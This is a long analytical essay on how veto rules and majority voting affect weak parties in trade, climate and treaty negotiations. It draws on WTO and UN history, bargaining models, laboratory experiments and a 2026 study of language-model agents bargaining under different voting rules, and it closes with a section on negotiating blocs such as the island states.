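The Uruguay Round began in 1986 and covered much more than tariffs, including services, investment rules and intellectual property. Most developing countries said they would not sign the agreements in these new areas. They had good reason to think this was safe, because the GATT obliged every member to give all the others its best tariff terms. A country that rejected the new agreements would therefore keep its existing access to the large markets. Raghavan reported in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* (1990) that some of their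 diplomats privately planned to reject the agreements and rely on that access.

In the spring of 1990, American negotiators settled on a plan that some of them called "the power play". They would put every agreement into a single package, the "single undertaking", which a country had to accept or reject as a whole. They would also create a new organization to hold the package and withdraw from the old treaty, the GATT. By Steinberg's account, European negotiators agreed to back the plan that October. Raghavan's report from the same month describes a more cautious European position, that leaving the GATT would be unwise for the moment but that the threat could serve as leverage later if too few countries accepted the results. The two accounts are consistent if the Europeans supported the single package at once but preferred to save the threat of withdrawal for later.

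The GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, put the plan into the draft treaty of December 1991, and it stayed in every later draft. In December 1993 the American and European trade chiefs brought their bilateral deals to Geneva and asked for the round to finish within eight days, according to Raghavan's *US, EC Press Others to Fall in Line* (1993). The final package contained a "GATT 1994", which Charnovitz's *Triangulating the World Trade Organization* (2002) describes as the existing agreement under a new name. This let the United States and others announce that they were leaving the old agreement. A developing country could no longer stay in the old system and keep its access to those countries' markets.

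Every country kept its veto, but the fallback, meaning what a country would have if it refused the deal, changed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the old GATT is worth 10 to a small exporter and the new package is worth 7. As long as the old treaty stands, the exporter does better by refusing. Once its largest customers leave, the old treaty is worth only 2, so the exporter does better by accepting. Signing gains it 5 compared with refusing, but leaves it 3 worse off than before the talks began. Consensus guarantees that a deal beats each party's fallback at the time of the decision, but it doesn't stop a stronger party from lowering that fallback first. A protocol that gave every AI agent a veto would have the same weakness if the largest buyers could move to another platform.

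Steinberg judges that most developing countries got little from the round and gave up a lot. They took on obligations they had long opposed. In return, rich countries promised to end their quotas on clothing and textiles, but they left most of the change until late in the schedule, and some American tariffs of around 15% remained. Judging the outcome by what the developing countries' negotiators had set out to get, Steinberg thinks some of these countries would have preferred the situation before the round. He does not claim that they lost from trade liberalization in general.

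### Why strong states keep the rule

Even if large states get their way in the end, consensus lets any state stop them. They tolerate this rule partly because it gives treaties legitimacy. A treaty that every government has consented to is easier to defend at home than one that a few large states carried with extra votes. Steinberg calls this gap between the formal equality of states and the way the bargaining works "organized hypocrisy."

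His more original answer is that powerful states use consensus to learn what others will accept. To write a final package that nobody rejects, American and European negotiators need to know what each government wants, what it fears, and how much it can persuade people at home to accept. Under weighted voting, they could ignore most governments, so they would learn little about them. Under consensus, they circulate a draft and watch who objects. An objection may show a government's limits, and silence suggests it can accept the text. The large states can check objections through their embassies and intelligence services, which makes bluffing risky. They revise the draft and try again until the package contains as much of what they want as the others will accept.

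If a weak state kept its limits to itself, the drafters would have no reason to accommodate it, and the final package would reflect the needs of states that had spoken up. A state that objects gets some of its needs into the text but also reveals how little it would take to satisfy it. Similarly, in the used-goods examples given earlier, a seller who reveals that she would take 20 can't expect much more than 20 from a skilled buyer.

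Interviews with American and European diplomats support the claim. They told Steinberg that legitimacy and information were both important reasons for writing consensus into the WTO's founding agreement. These are recollections from the winning side, and officials may well give tidier reasons afterward than they had at the time. But a large state would find the information useful whatever its motive for keeping the rule.

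### Objections to Steinberg

Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, thinks this picture leaves out persuasion. He interviewed more than fifty ambassadors and senior officials during the Doha Round, which began in 2001, and argues that governments often don't know their own interests when talks start. Even the largest developing-country delegations admitted they didn't really know their fallback. If so, drafters can't simply infer each government's limits from its objections, because those limits take shape during the talks. A small state with a good argument may then change what a larger one wants. Wolfe also points out that an observer can rarely tell why nobody objected, since silence may follow a threat, a favor or a good argument.

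He also notes that most countries failed to reach their opening goals in the Uruguay Round, including the United States, which asked for an end to farm subsidies and got much less. This is weaker evidence against Steinberg than it looks, because it shows one strong party limiting another. Europe had large subsidies of its own and the power to resist. Wolfe's account of the single undertaking complicates the story of the power play, because some people trace the idea to the round's launch in 1986 and others to discussions in 1991 about how to settle disputes. But the withdrawal from the old GATT had the same effect on those who wanted to stay, regardless of who first thought of the idea.

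*An Institutional Theory of WTO Decision-Making* (Winham, 2006) offers a rival explanation of trade bargaining by comparing the WTO with the US Congress. In both, many members with different interests must assemble large packages. They create committees, chairs and staff because these make it easier to find deals and keep them from unraveling. Winham rejects the view that institutions merely mirror the distribution of power. His theory gives small states their own reason to value these institutions, since they could never negotiate with more than a hundred countries one by one. It explains less about how the gains are divided, which was Steinberg's question.

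Events after 2002 raise a more serious difficulty. Steinberg had expected power to spread as the WTO grew, and lasting cooperation among developing countries to make results more balanced but less frequent. The Doha Round then stalled for years. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd read the stalemate partly as a sign that developing countries and their coalitions could now affect the outcome. They also report skeptics' reply that, for the poorest members, these coalitions have reduced the appearance of exclusion more than exclusion itself.

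Both readings can be right, because a state may be able to block a bad deal without being able to get a good one. *Decision making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that consensus inherently favors the status quo and that members are not equally able to sustain a veto. India can hold out for years, while a country that depends on one large donor may give in within days. *Power politics in the WTO* (2003), which draws on interviews with developing-country delegates to the 2001 meeting in Doha, accuses powerful states of intimidation, threats and bribery there. A campaign group published it, so its tone is unsurprising, but the tactics it describes are the ones we would expect from Steinberg's theory.

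### Vetoes at the climate conferences

Climate talks are a useful second test because no country can opt out of sharing the atmosphere. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they have worked by consensus since their first conference in 1995.

At Copenhagen in December 2009, fewer than thirty leaders negotiated an accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of it among themselves. When the chair put it to the full conference, a handful of states objected, including Tuvalu (population about 10,000), Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela. The veto worked for weak states in the narrow sense that the accord never became a formal decision, because the conference could only "take note" of it.

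The success did not last, as around 140 countries endorsed the accord anyway, partly because it came with a promise of money. The United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had opposed the accord. Small states also disagreed about whether it should be blocked. The president of the Maldives, which is as exposed to rising seas as Tuvalu, pleaded with the others to accept it.

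Much of the accord's substance came back a year later in Cancún as a set of draft decisions. Bolivia objected again, arguing that the emission pledges were so weak that they would allow about four degrees of warming. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was chairing the talks, replied that consensus did not give one country a right of veto. She promised to record Bolivia's objection and gaveled the decisions through to loud applause. They would not have counted as consensus under the WTO's definition. But the decisions stood and the other governments carried them out, which shows that a lone objector can use a veto only if the chair is willing to recognize it.

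Chairs have also overruled large states, but Russia was able to retaliate in a way that Bolivia could not. At Doha in 2012, the Qatari president of the conference gaveled through a package while Russia was trying to object. At the next session, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus refused to approve the agenda of one of the two main working bodies, so that body lost its two weeks of meetings.

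The 2024 climate conference in Baku had to set a new finance target. On the last Saturday, negotiators for small island states and the least developed countries walked out of a consultation with the chair, saying that nobody had listened to them. They had asked for guaranteed minimum shares of the money, 39 billion dollars a year for the islands and 220 billion for the least developed countries. Hours later the conference adopted a goal of at least 300 billion a year by 2035 for all developing countries together, without those minimum shares. The previous day's draft had set the goal at 250 billion. India protested that the chair had declared the goal adopted before India could speak.

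The two groups together had more than seventy members, far too many for a chair to overrule as Espinosa had overruled Bolivia. They returned to the talks and let the decision pass, probably because their fallback was poor. Without a deal they would have had no new target, and Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris climate agreement, was to take office in two months. The walkout may have helped to raise the total, though other developing countries were also pressing for more money.

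### When someone else holds the veto

Consensus gives every party a veto, including any that wants no treaty, so some small states would rather vote. In 2011 Papua New Guinea, a member of the Alliance of Small Island States, joined Mexico in proposing an amendment to the climate convention. It would let parties adopt most decisions by a three-quarters majority if all efforts to reach consensus failed. The proposal has never won enough support.

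It may look strange for a weaker country to offer to give up its veto. But the veto is valuable only to a party that can live with the status quo, and low-lying islands can't. Lupel and colleagues warn that people in states such as Tuvalu could see their whole country disappear. Under consensus, the government that cares least about climate change decides how far everyone can go. Under a three-quarters rule, if every party voted, it would take 50 of the convention's 198 parties to stop a decision. An oil exporter would need many allies to do that, while small states are numerous enough to do it among themselves if they agree. (How these trade-offs work out in general is a matter for formal models of voting.)

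The talks on a treaty against plastic pollution have followed the same pattern. The provisional rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but several large and oil-producing countries disputed that rule in 2023, and negotiators have continued to work by consensus. In late 2024, more than 100 countries, including many small island states, backed a proposal to set a global target for reducing plastic production. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers refused. The chair offered two more drafts at Geneva in August 2025, but the session ended without agreement. Delegates met again in February 2026 only to elect a new chair. Consensus has given producers a veto that works against weaker parties, such as islands whose beaches collect other countries' waste.

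At the WTO, large members now use the consensus rule against each other and against the majority. Since 2017 the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear new cases. A newer dispute concerns agreements that only some members join, which can be added to the WTO's rulebook only if all members consent, including those who stay outside. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the status of one such agreement, on electronic commerce, while Singapore and China defended interim arrangements for it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that by October the United States had criticized the WTO's director-general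 for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the European Union had defended her right to do so.

Small and poor countries are on both sides of the dispute over such partial agreements. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has nothing good to say about them, yet two thirds of its members have joined one on investment. India and South Africa blocked that agreement from entering the WTO rulebook in 2024. The group may reasonably fear that large members will use partial agreements to move the main negotiations to a place where outsiders have no veto, doing slowly what the United States and Europe did all at once in 1994. But its members have also seen other countries' objections hold up a deal that most of them wanted.

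In September 2026 India proposed conditions for partial agreements, though Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether India's resistance to them is softening. The WTO (2026) held reform talks that October, with decision-making as one of four subjects. Any change would itself need consensus in practice, which looked unlikely in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

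### Outvoted powers can stay out

Small states have done well in some treaties that governments adopted by vote rather than by consensus. In Rome in July 1998, governments adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. Small states had been among the court's strongest supporters. The United States had wanted the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to control which cases the court could take. It lost on that point and voted against the statute, as did China and Israel. Under consensus, the United States could have kept the talks going until it got its way or everyone gave up.

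But a vote on a text does not bind a state that refuses to join. The United States, China and India have never become members, and Russia signed but did not ratify. From 2002 the United States also pressed other governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court, and it cut military aid to some that refused. Here the outside pressure came after the vote, whereas in the Uruguay Round it came before the decision.

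The court could nevertheless open in 2002 and try people without these countries' participation, because it has jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them. The Law of the Sea Convention, by contrast, needed the states that had been outvoted. Governments adopted it in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, over American opposition to its rules on deep-sea mining. Most industrialized countries, which had the money and technology needed for mining, then stayed out. In 1994 the majority agreed to rewrite those rules largely to suit them, though the United States still did not join.

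Majority voting helps weak states most when a treaty can achieve its aim without the strong ones, which a climate treaty can't. Small island states produce well under 1% of the world's emissions, so if the largest emitters stayed outside the treaty, the sea would rise almost as fast as it would with no treaty, even if the islands won every vote.

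## When does a veto help a weak party more than majority voting?

Treaty talks differ in so many ways that the effect of the voting rule is hard to isolate. Economists therefore use models and laboratory games in which they change only the number of votes a deal needs. They find that a veto is worth most to a party that can do without a deal, while a party that badly needs a deal can often expect more from a majority vote.

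### How a proposer buys votes

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model in 1989. A group of n parties has to divide a surplus worth 1, and all of them get nothing if they never agree. The game goes in rounds:

1. A lottery makes one party the proposer. Every party has the same chance, 1/n.
2. The proposer names a share for each party.
3. Everyone votes. If at least q parties vote yes, counting the proposer, the game ends and each party gets its share.
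4. If the offer fails, the surplus shrinks to d times its size and a new round begins with a new lottery.

The number d is called the discount factor. With d = 0.9, each failed offer costs the group a tenth of what was left.

The proposer needs to know the smallest share that a party would accept. After a failed offer, the remaining surplus is d, and nobody knows who will propose next, so each party expects an average share of d/n. A party will therefore vote for any offer of at least d/n. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own. It buys them at that price, offers the other parties nothing, and keeps

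1 − d(q − 1)/n.

The first offer passes, because every party whose vote the proposer needs has reason to accept. (This assumes that parties behave the same way in every round, whatever happened before. If they can punish or reward one another for earlier rounds, many other divisions are possible.)

With three parties and d = 0.9, the proposer must offer a party 0.9/3 = 0.3 to win its vote. Majority rule requires two votes (q = 2), including the proposer's own, so the proposer gives one party 0.3, gives the other nothing and keeps 0.7. Unanimity requires all three votes (q = 3), so the proposer gives each of the other parties 0.3 and keeps 0.4.

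Before the lottery, each party expects one third under either rule. With majority voting, it has equal chances of getting 0.7, 0.3 or nothing. With unanimity, it gets 0.4 a third of the time and 0.3 otherwise. Among equals, a veto therefore removes the risk of ending up with nothing and leaves the average unchanged.

The proposer's advantage under majority rule remains large in big groups. With 101 parties and the same discount factor, the proposer keeps about 55% of the surplus if it needs 51 votes and about 11% if it needs all 101.

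### Why a poor fallback can be an advantage

The parties in this model are equally strong. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) gives them different fallbacks, which they receive if the talks collapse. Each failed offer risks that collapse but does not shrink the amount to be divided.

Suppose three parties have 100 points to divide, and their fallbacks are 40, 10 and 10, which leaves a surplus of 40. If an offer fails, the talks collapse with probability one half.

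Start with unanimity. The price of a party's vote is what it can expect after a rejection, which is half its fallback plus half of what another round is worth to it. Together the three prices come to 80, because the parties share 100 if the talks go on and 60 if they collapse. A proposer who pays the other two their prices therefore has 20 points more than its own price. Each party proposes a third of the time, so this bonus adds 20/3, or about 6.7, to what it expects from a round. Writing y for that expected payoff and r for the fallback:

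y = (y/2 + r/2) + 6.7, which gives y = r + 13.3.

The strong party can expect 53.3 points and each weak party 23.3. Each party gets its fallback plus a third of the surplus, which is Nash's bargaining solution. Miller and colleagues show that this holds whatever the risk of collapse. This puts each party above or below a third of the 100 points by the gap between its own fallback and the average one. A party with a below-average fallback can therefore expect less than a third.

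Under majority rule, a proposer needs only one other vote and looks for the cheapest. Suppose for now that this is always a weak party's vote, at a price of z. A weak party then gets 100 − z when it proposes, z when the other weak party proposes, and z half the time when the strong party proposes:

y = (100 − z)/3 + z/3 + z/6 = 33.3 + z/6.

The smallest offer a weak party will accept is again half its fallback plus half the value of another round, so z = 5 + y/2. Solving the two equations gives z = 23.6 and an expected payoff of y = 37.3 for each weak party. The strong party gets 76.4 when it proposes and nothing otherwise, an average of 25.5. Winning its vote would take an offer of 25.5/2 + 40/2 = 32.7, which is more than 23.6, so the others are right to leave it out.

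The weak parties expect about 37 points each with majority voting and 23 with a veto. With majority voting, the strong party expects 25, less than the 40 it would have had without a deal. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that under any rule short of unanimity, if the first offer always passes, the party with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff.

Majority voting also changes what a strong party gains from threats. If the strong party cuts one weak party's fallback from 10 to 0, the weak party's expected payoff drops from 23 to 17 under unanimity but rises slightly, from 37 to 39, under majority rule, because every proposer now wants the vote of the party that will accept a smaller share. The United States and Europe worsened the fallbacks of reluctant countries in much this way in the Uruguay Round.

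A weak party could still reasonably prefer the veto. Under majority rule it gets nothing one time in six, when the strong party proposes and picks the other weak party as its partner. Under unanimity it never gets less than 16.7. If getting nothing would ruin the party, that guarantee may matter more to it than a higher average.

The model also assumes that a majority can bind the party it outvotes. A majority of states often can't, as the United States showed by refusing to join the International Criminal Court. Similarly, a large buyer on a trading platform may be able to take its business elsewhere. If the strong party can leave with its 40 points, the other two gain little by outvoting it.

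Majority rule can even produce deals that leave every party worse off than its fallback. Suppose each of three parties has a fallback of 70, and a failed offer ends the talks only one time in ten. A party will then vote for an offer of 0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 70 = 37, which is what it can expect if the offer fails. The proposer can give one party 37 and keep 63, which leaves all three below 70. The partner votes yes because a rejection would probably lead to another round in which it might get nothing. Under unanimity, any party could insist on its 70.

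### What people did with real money

Miller and colleagues tested the theory on 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, worth 30 euros, and each failed offer carried a one-in-three risk of ending the negotiation. The table shows the games with unequal fallbacks, with payoffs in the same order as the fallbacks.

| Fallbacks | Voting rule | First offers that passed | Predicted payoffs | Average payoffs |
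|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |

A player with a fallback of zero earned about 33 tokens under majority rule and about 12 under unanimity. This is the clearest evidence that a veto can be the worse rule for a party with a poor fallback, and the reason is the one the theory gives. In games with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, when a player with a fallback of zero proposed under majority rule, the most common offer was 60 for the proposer, 40 for the other weak player and nothing for the strong one. That offer passed 95% of the time.

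Majority voting hurt the strong players less than predicted, because proposers offered more than they had to and many offered something to everyone. Only the players with a fallback of 60 earned significantly less than the others.

Unanimity also wasted more of the surplus. A group's total was 100 tokens with a deal and 60 without one, so the averages imply that about four in ten unanimity games ended in collapse, compared with about one in eight majority games. A collapse left a weak player with nothing and a strong one with up to 60 tokens. Weak players often helped cause the collapse. With fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, strong proposers most often proposed keeping 70 tokens and giving each weak player 15. The weak players each accepted this only 60 to 65% of the time, and it passed in 30% of cases. On average, a player with a fallback of zero who cast the only no vote lost substantially by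 doing so.

A few players with a veto still accepted a loss. Their fallback was 60, but they voted for offers of 50 or 40, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or because they misunderstood the game.

### Vetoes slow down equals too

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that requiring more votes for a decision makes a group less likely to harm any one member, but leads members to spend more time and effort holding out for a better share.

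Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013) with 48 Oxford students who had equal fallbacks. Groups of three divided 20 pounds, and each failed round cost them a tenth of the money. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round offers passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arose because players with a veto were more likely to reject offers about as good as what they could expect from another round. They rejected such offers 64% of the time, compared with 48% for players without a veto.

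Offers were much fairer under unanimity, where almost every proposal gave all three players at least 30% of the money. Under majority rule, about half of the first proposals were equal three-way splits, but players soon learned that they needed only one partner. In the last ten games, more than three quarters of the proposals gave somebody nothing.

A second experiment, with 101 students, casts some doubt on the idea that a veto makes people stubborn. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) compared groups of three and seven, and this time each failed round halved the money. Unanimity again lowered the share of offers that passed, from 88% to 74% in small groups and from 75% to 67% in large ones. But given the same offer, voters were no more likely to reject it under unanimity, except for low offers in groups of three. In large groups, players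 with a veto accepted offers below an equal share more often than players without one.

Much of the delay therefore comes from the number of people who must all agree. In groups of seven under unanimity, players accepted 91% of other people's offers. If six voters decided independently at that rate, all six would accept only 57% of the time. The actual figure was higher, probably because an offer that pleases one voter tends to please the others. An agent platform that gave hundreds of parties a veto would have the same problem on a larger scale, even if every agent was reasonable.

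The delay occurs even without a lottery to choose proposers. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, let 105 people in Vienna propose and accept divisions of a sum of money whenever they liked, while the sum shrank by a tenth every ten seconds. Groups lost 15% of the money under unanimity and 4% under majority rule. On average, each player therefore got about 28% of the original sum with a veto and 32% without one.

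But unanimity produced far more equal results: 90% of its deals were exact three-way splits, whereas 72% of majority deals gave one player nothing. Equal parties who fear exclusion might well accept the roughly four-point loss seen here in exchange for a veto.

The proposer's advantage also vanished in this freer setting. Under majority rule, the person who first suggested the winning division often got less than their partner. Tremewan and Vanberg think this is because an excluded player could break up a pair only by offering one of them more than half. Weaker parties may gain from a rule that lets anyone propose at any time, although these players all had the same skill and the same screen.

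### Bluffing and fixed demands

Players in most of these experiments knew one another's fallbacks. AI agents usually don't, and a veto gives them a reason to exaggerate their own. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) analyzes a two-round game with one proposer and two responders, in which each responder's fallback is known only to itself. Under unanimity, a responder can vote no in the first round to suggest that it can do without a deal, so that the proposer will have to offer more. Under majority rule, the same vote may lead the proposer to turn to the other responder instead.

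Piazolo and Vanberg's companion experiment (2025) confirmed that under unanimity, people vote no as a signal and reach fewer agreements. The results under majority rule were mixed. Secrecy about fallbacks makes a veto more valuable to a party with a poor one, because that party can pretend to have better options. But if it bluffs and the talks collapse, it loses more than a party that does have better options.

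Fixed demands can have a similar effect even when there are no secrets. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models bargaining in which each party may announce before a round that it will reject anything below a certain share, and the announcement binds it with some probability. An AI agent whose user has set a minimum price is in a similar position. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which parties demand too much and delay agreement, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. If a deal needs fewer than all the parties, even all but one, every equilibrium in the paper's analysis is efficient, because a party that demands too much risks being left out.

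Requiring all but one vote would leave parties out less often than simple majority does, but no party would keep the guarantee that a veto gives it. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, each party in a group of seven equals would get nothing one time in seven under this rule, compared with three times in seven under simple majority. If fallbacks differed, the party with the best fallback would be the most likely to be left out, since it would have to be offered the most for its vote. But even a small chance of exclusion may be too much for a party that can't survive a bad result.

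People don't always exclude a third party when they can. In Merkel and Vanberg (2019), *Legislative bargaining with joint production*, players first earned the money together by completing a task, and few then tried to cut anybody out, even under majority rule. Complexity may also protect weak players. In the three-player majority games in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), proposers found it harder to identify and exploit weak partners when the game had more rounds. Neither effect is sure to carry over to AI agents. An agent told to maximize its user's payoff may care less about who earned the money, and a capable one may be better at working out which player will accept the smallest share.

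### When one agent controls the ballot

The value of a veto depends on who may propose. In the example with fallbacks of 40, 10 and 10, each party had an equal chance of making the next offer. If the same party makes every offer instead, a responder who refuses gets either its fallback r, if the talks collapse, or the same offer again, if they continue, each with probability 1/2. The least it will accept, z, therefore satisfies z = r/2 + z/2, which gives z = r. A party that makes every offer can thus hold the others to their fallbacks, even if each of them has a veto.

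In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), AI agents played a game of this kind. Three copies of the same model each spoke for a different group and had orders to earn as much as possible for it. One of these representatives, the proposer, picked the only plan that the three would vote on at the end. If the plan failed, every group got its fallback.

Ali first compared voting rules using GPT-4.1 in 12 conflict games. Each game had a menu of eight plans, exactly one of which left all three groups better off than their fallbacks, and was run under both rules. After an opening offer and two counteroffers, the proposer made a final offer once after seeing only the plans the others had named and once after also seeing their messages, which gave 24 final votes under each rule.

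The agents passed 15 of the 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off than its fallback. They passed only two under unanimity, and both helped everyone. The difference came from the conflict between the groups. In six other games where the groups' interests were aligned, the agents passed the best plan every time under either rule.

Requiring all three votes would have blocked all 15 harmful deals if the offers and votes had stayed the same. Over all 18 games, the worst-off group scored about five points higher under unanimity, on a scale of 0 to 100. But the veto mostly replaced harmful deals with no deal, because hardly anyone suggested the plan that would have helped all three groups. Under unanimity, the proposer put that plan to a vote only twice, and the other two representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers.

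These results look worse for the outvoted party than we would expect if weak parties attract partners by accepting less. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, a proposer can divide the points in any way, so a needy party can offer its vote for a small share. Ali's agents had to choose from a fixed list of plans, and a group could lose because the plan that suited the other two was bad for it. Majority voting is more dangerous to a weak party when nobody can adjust the terms of a deal.

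### A good request that never reached the vote

Ali then tested whether a threatened party could get a better plan onto the ballot by asking for it. These games used Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B model and always required unanimity. The representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favorite plan could publicly request one plan before the vote. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Threatened group | Third group |
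|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the threatened party requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The threatened party voted no, and everyone got the fallback. A record of the vote alone would make that party look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a deal that would have helped all three groups. The proposer also hurt its own group, since it could have gained 16 points by offering the other compromise.

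In all 60 games of the final experiment, the threatened party requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only six. Two of the four plans helped every group, so a proposer choosing at random would have done so in about 30 games. The proposer usually chose the plan with the highest payoff on the list and overlooked that one party was sure to reject it.

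Telling the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from six to 31 out of 60 games. This was an increase of 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18.8 to 58.5. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that the plan needed three yes votes, but only one copy saw the counts. The groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement only with the counts in 26 games, and only without them in one game.

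An earlier version of the experiment had produced an even larger rise, from one to 37 out of 60, but there the proposer with the counts was also the only one to get the reminder. The final version shows that the counts helped by themselves. They don't show that the proposer had learned to think ahead, since an agent could succeed by picking any plan with a three next to it. And even with the counts, the result was only about as good as choosing at random. Always putting the threatened party's request to the vote would have offered a mutual gain in every game, though Ali did not test such a rule. (Handing the draft to a neutral third party is another possible cure for a proposer's control.)

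The voters never saw the counts. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the threatened party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. But each voter saw a direct comparison between its own payoff and its fallback, which made the decision easier, and Ali had chosen the model partly for its ability to reject losing offers. A smaller candidate, with 30 billion parameters, did not take part because it got 22 of 24 screening decisions right, one short of the pass mark. Weaker agents may well use a veto less reliably.

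A plan can pass under a veto rule and still be unfair. In the example, the requested plan gives the three groups gains of 10, 16 and 18 points over their fallbacks, and the other compromise gives them 16, 5 and 8. Nash's benchmark, the product of the gains, is 2,880 for the requested plan and 640 for the other. Both plans would pass, and both have a count of three. When proposers given the counts offered a mutual gain, they chose the threatened party's request 17 times and the compromise that suited themselves 14 times. A more skilled proposer would probably choose the self-serving compromise more often, since it passes just as easily and gives the proposer a larger gain.

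Ali's games don show how a capability gap affects the outcome, because the same model played all three roles in each study. The payoffs were known, the menu was short, and there was only one final offer, so a party could not reject a plan and wait for a better one. Ali tested the counts on one model and only under unanimity, and used GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, to compare the two voting rules. A more capable proposer might find more compromises, but it might also talk a weaker voter into accepting a loss, which players in these games had little chance to do.

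### Which kind of weakness can a veto help?

A veto can help an agent with poor bargaining skill avoid the worst deals. To use it, the agent only has to compare an offer with its fallback, which is much easier than negotiating a good price. But Bergemann and colleagues observed some leading models accepting deals worse than no deal, so this protection can fail. Even when used correctly, a veto only ensures that the agent does no worse than its fallback, so it can still get a poor price. Majority voting among three or more parties may help such an agent if others compete for its vote, but a skilled proposer could also play two unskilled agents off against each other. None of the experiments here tests either possibility.

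An agent that can't keep up with the talks is safer under unanimity than under consensus or majority rule, because it can block a draft it hasn't had time to read by not voting. But one slow agent can hold up everyone, which gives the others a reason to leave it out of the next negotiation.

The choice between a veto and majority voting is hardest for a party with a poor fallback. A veto protects what the party already has, so it is the better rule when a majority could take that away, when the deal is a fixed package, or when the party couldn't survive a bad result. If the parties can divide the gains freely and the strong ones must accept the outcome, the weak party can usually expect more from majority voting. For example, a tenant with nowhere else to go gets little from the right to refuse a lease, but may do much better in a group where the landlord needs one more vote and the tenant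 would ask for the least in return.

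## What do weak parties gain by negotiating as a bloc?

Weak states usually negotiate in blocs, which clearly help countries that lack the staff to follow the talks. It is less certain that blocs also win their members a larger share of the surplus, and in one simple model members get a smaller share than they would by negotiating separately.

### How a bloc divides the work

The members of a bloc first meet in a caucus to agree on a mandate, which sets out what they will ask for and how far their negotiators may give way. During the session they meet again, often every morning, to exchange news and adjust the mandate. In each negotiating room one member speaks for the bloc, so the others can go elsewhere.

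Negotiating as a bloc helps small delegations follow talks that take place in many rooms at once. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, studied countries with at most 11 million people, which sent an average of four delegates to each UN climate meeting between 1995 and 2007. At the 2014 conference in Lima, at least 17 official meetings ran at the same time. Ten delegations of four could cover 17 meetings between them if they trust one another's reports.

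A bloc also lets delegates specialize. The political scientist Diana Panke and others have found that one person in a small delegation has to handle several subjects. The Least Developed Countries Group assigns its members to different technical areas, according to DDRN's *Power and Participation in Climate Negotiations*. Barbados had a more informal understanding with a few friendly delegations, including Mauritius and Singapore, that they would phone if its interests came up in a room where it had no delegate.

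### What the island states won

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is the best-known bloc of weak countries. Twenty-four island states founded it in 1990 for the climate talks, and it now has 39 members. Even together, they have less than 1% of the world's land, people and output. AOSIS has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter, as Wilkinson and Gmeiner (2025) note in *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*.

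The early successes of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) were seats on decision-making bodies. The bureau that steers the climate talks had seats only for the UN's five regional groups until the island states won their own. They later gained seats on other bodies, including the boards of the Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund, as Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012) recount in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*. AOSIS also helped to get the 1.5-degree limit on warming into the Paris Agreement of 2015. Tufts Hemispheres' *AOSIS and the Politics of Climate Survival* (2026) lists another success, the fund for loss and damage from climate change, which governments agreed to create in 2022. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had demanded that fund too, so AOSIS can't take all the credit.

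The island states have had much less success in getting other countries to cut emissions. In 1994 AOSIS proposed a protocol under which industrialized countries would cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target of only about 5% for these countries, with a later deadline of 2008–2012. Large countries give up little when they grant seats or agree to long-term goals, but deep emissions cuts are expensive for them, however well the bloc is organized.

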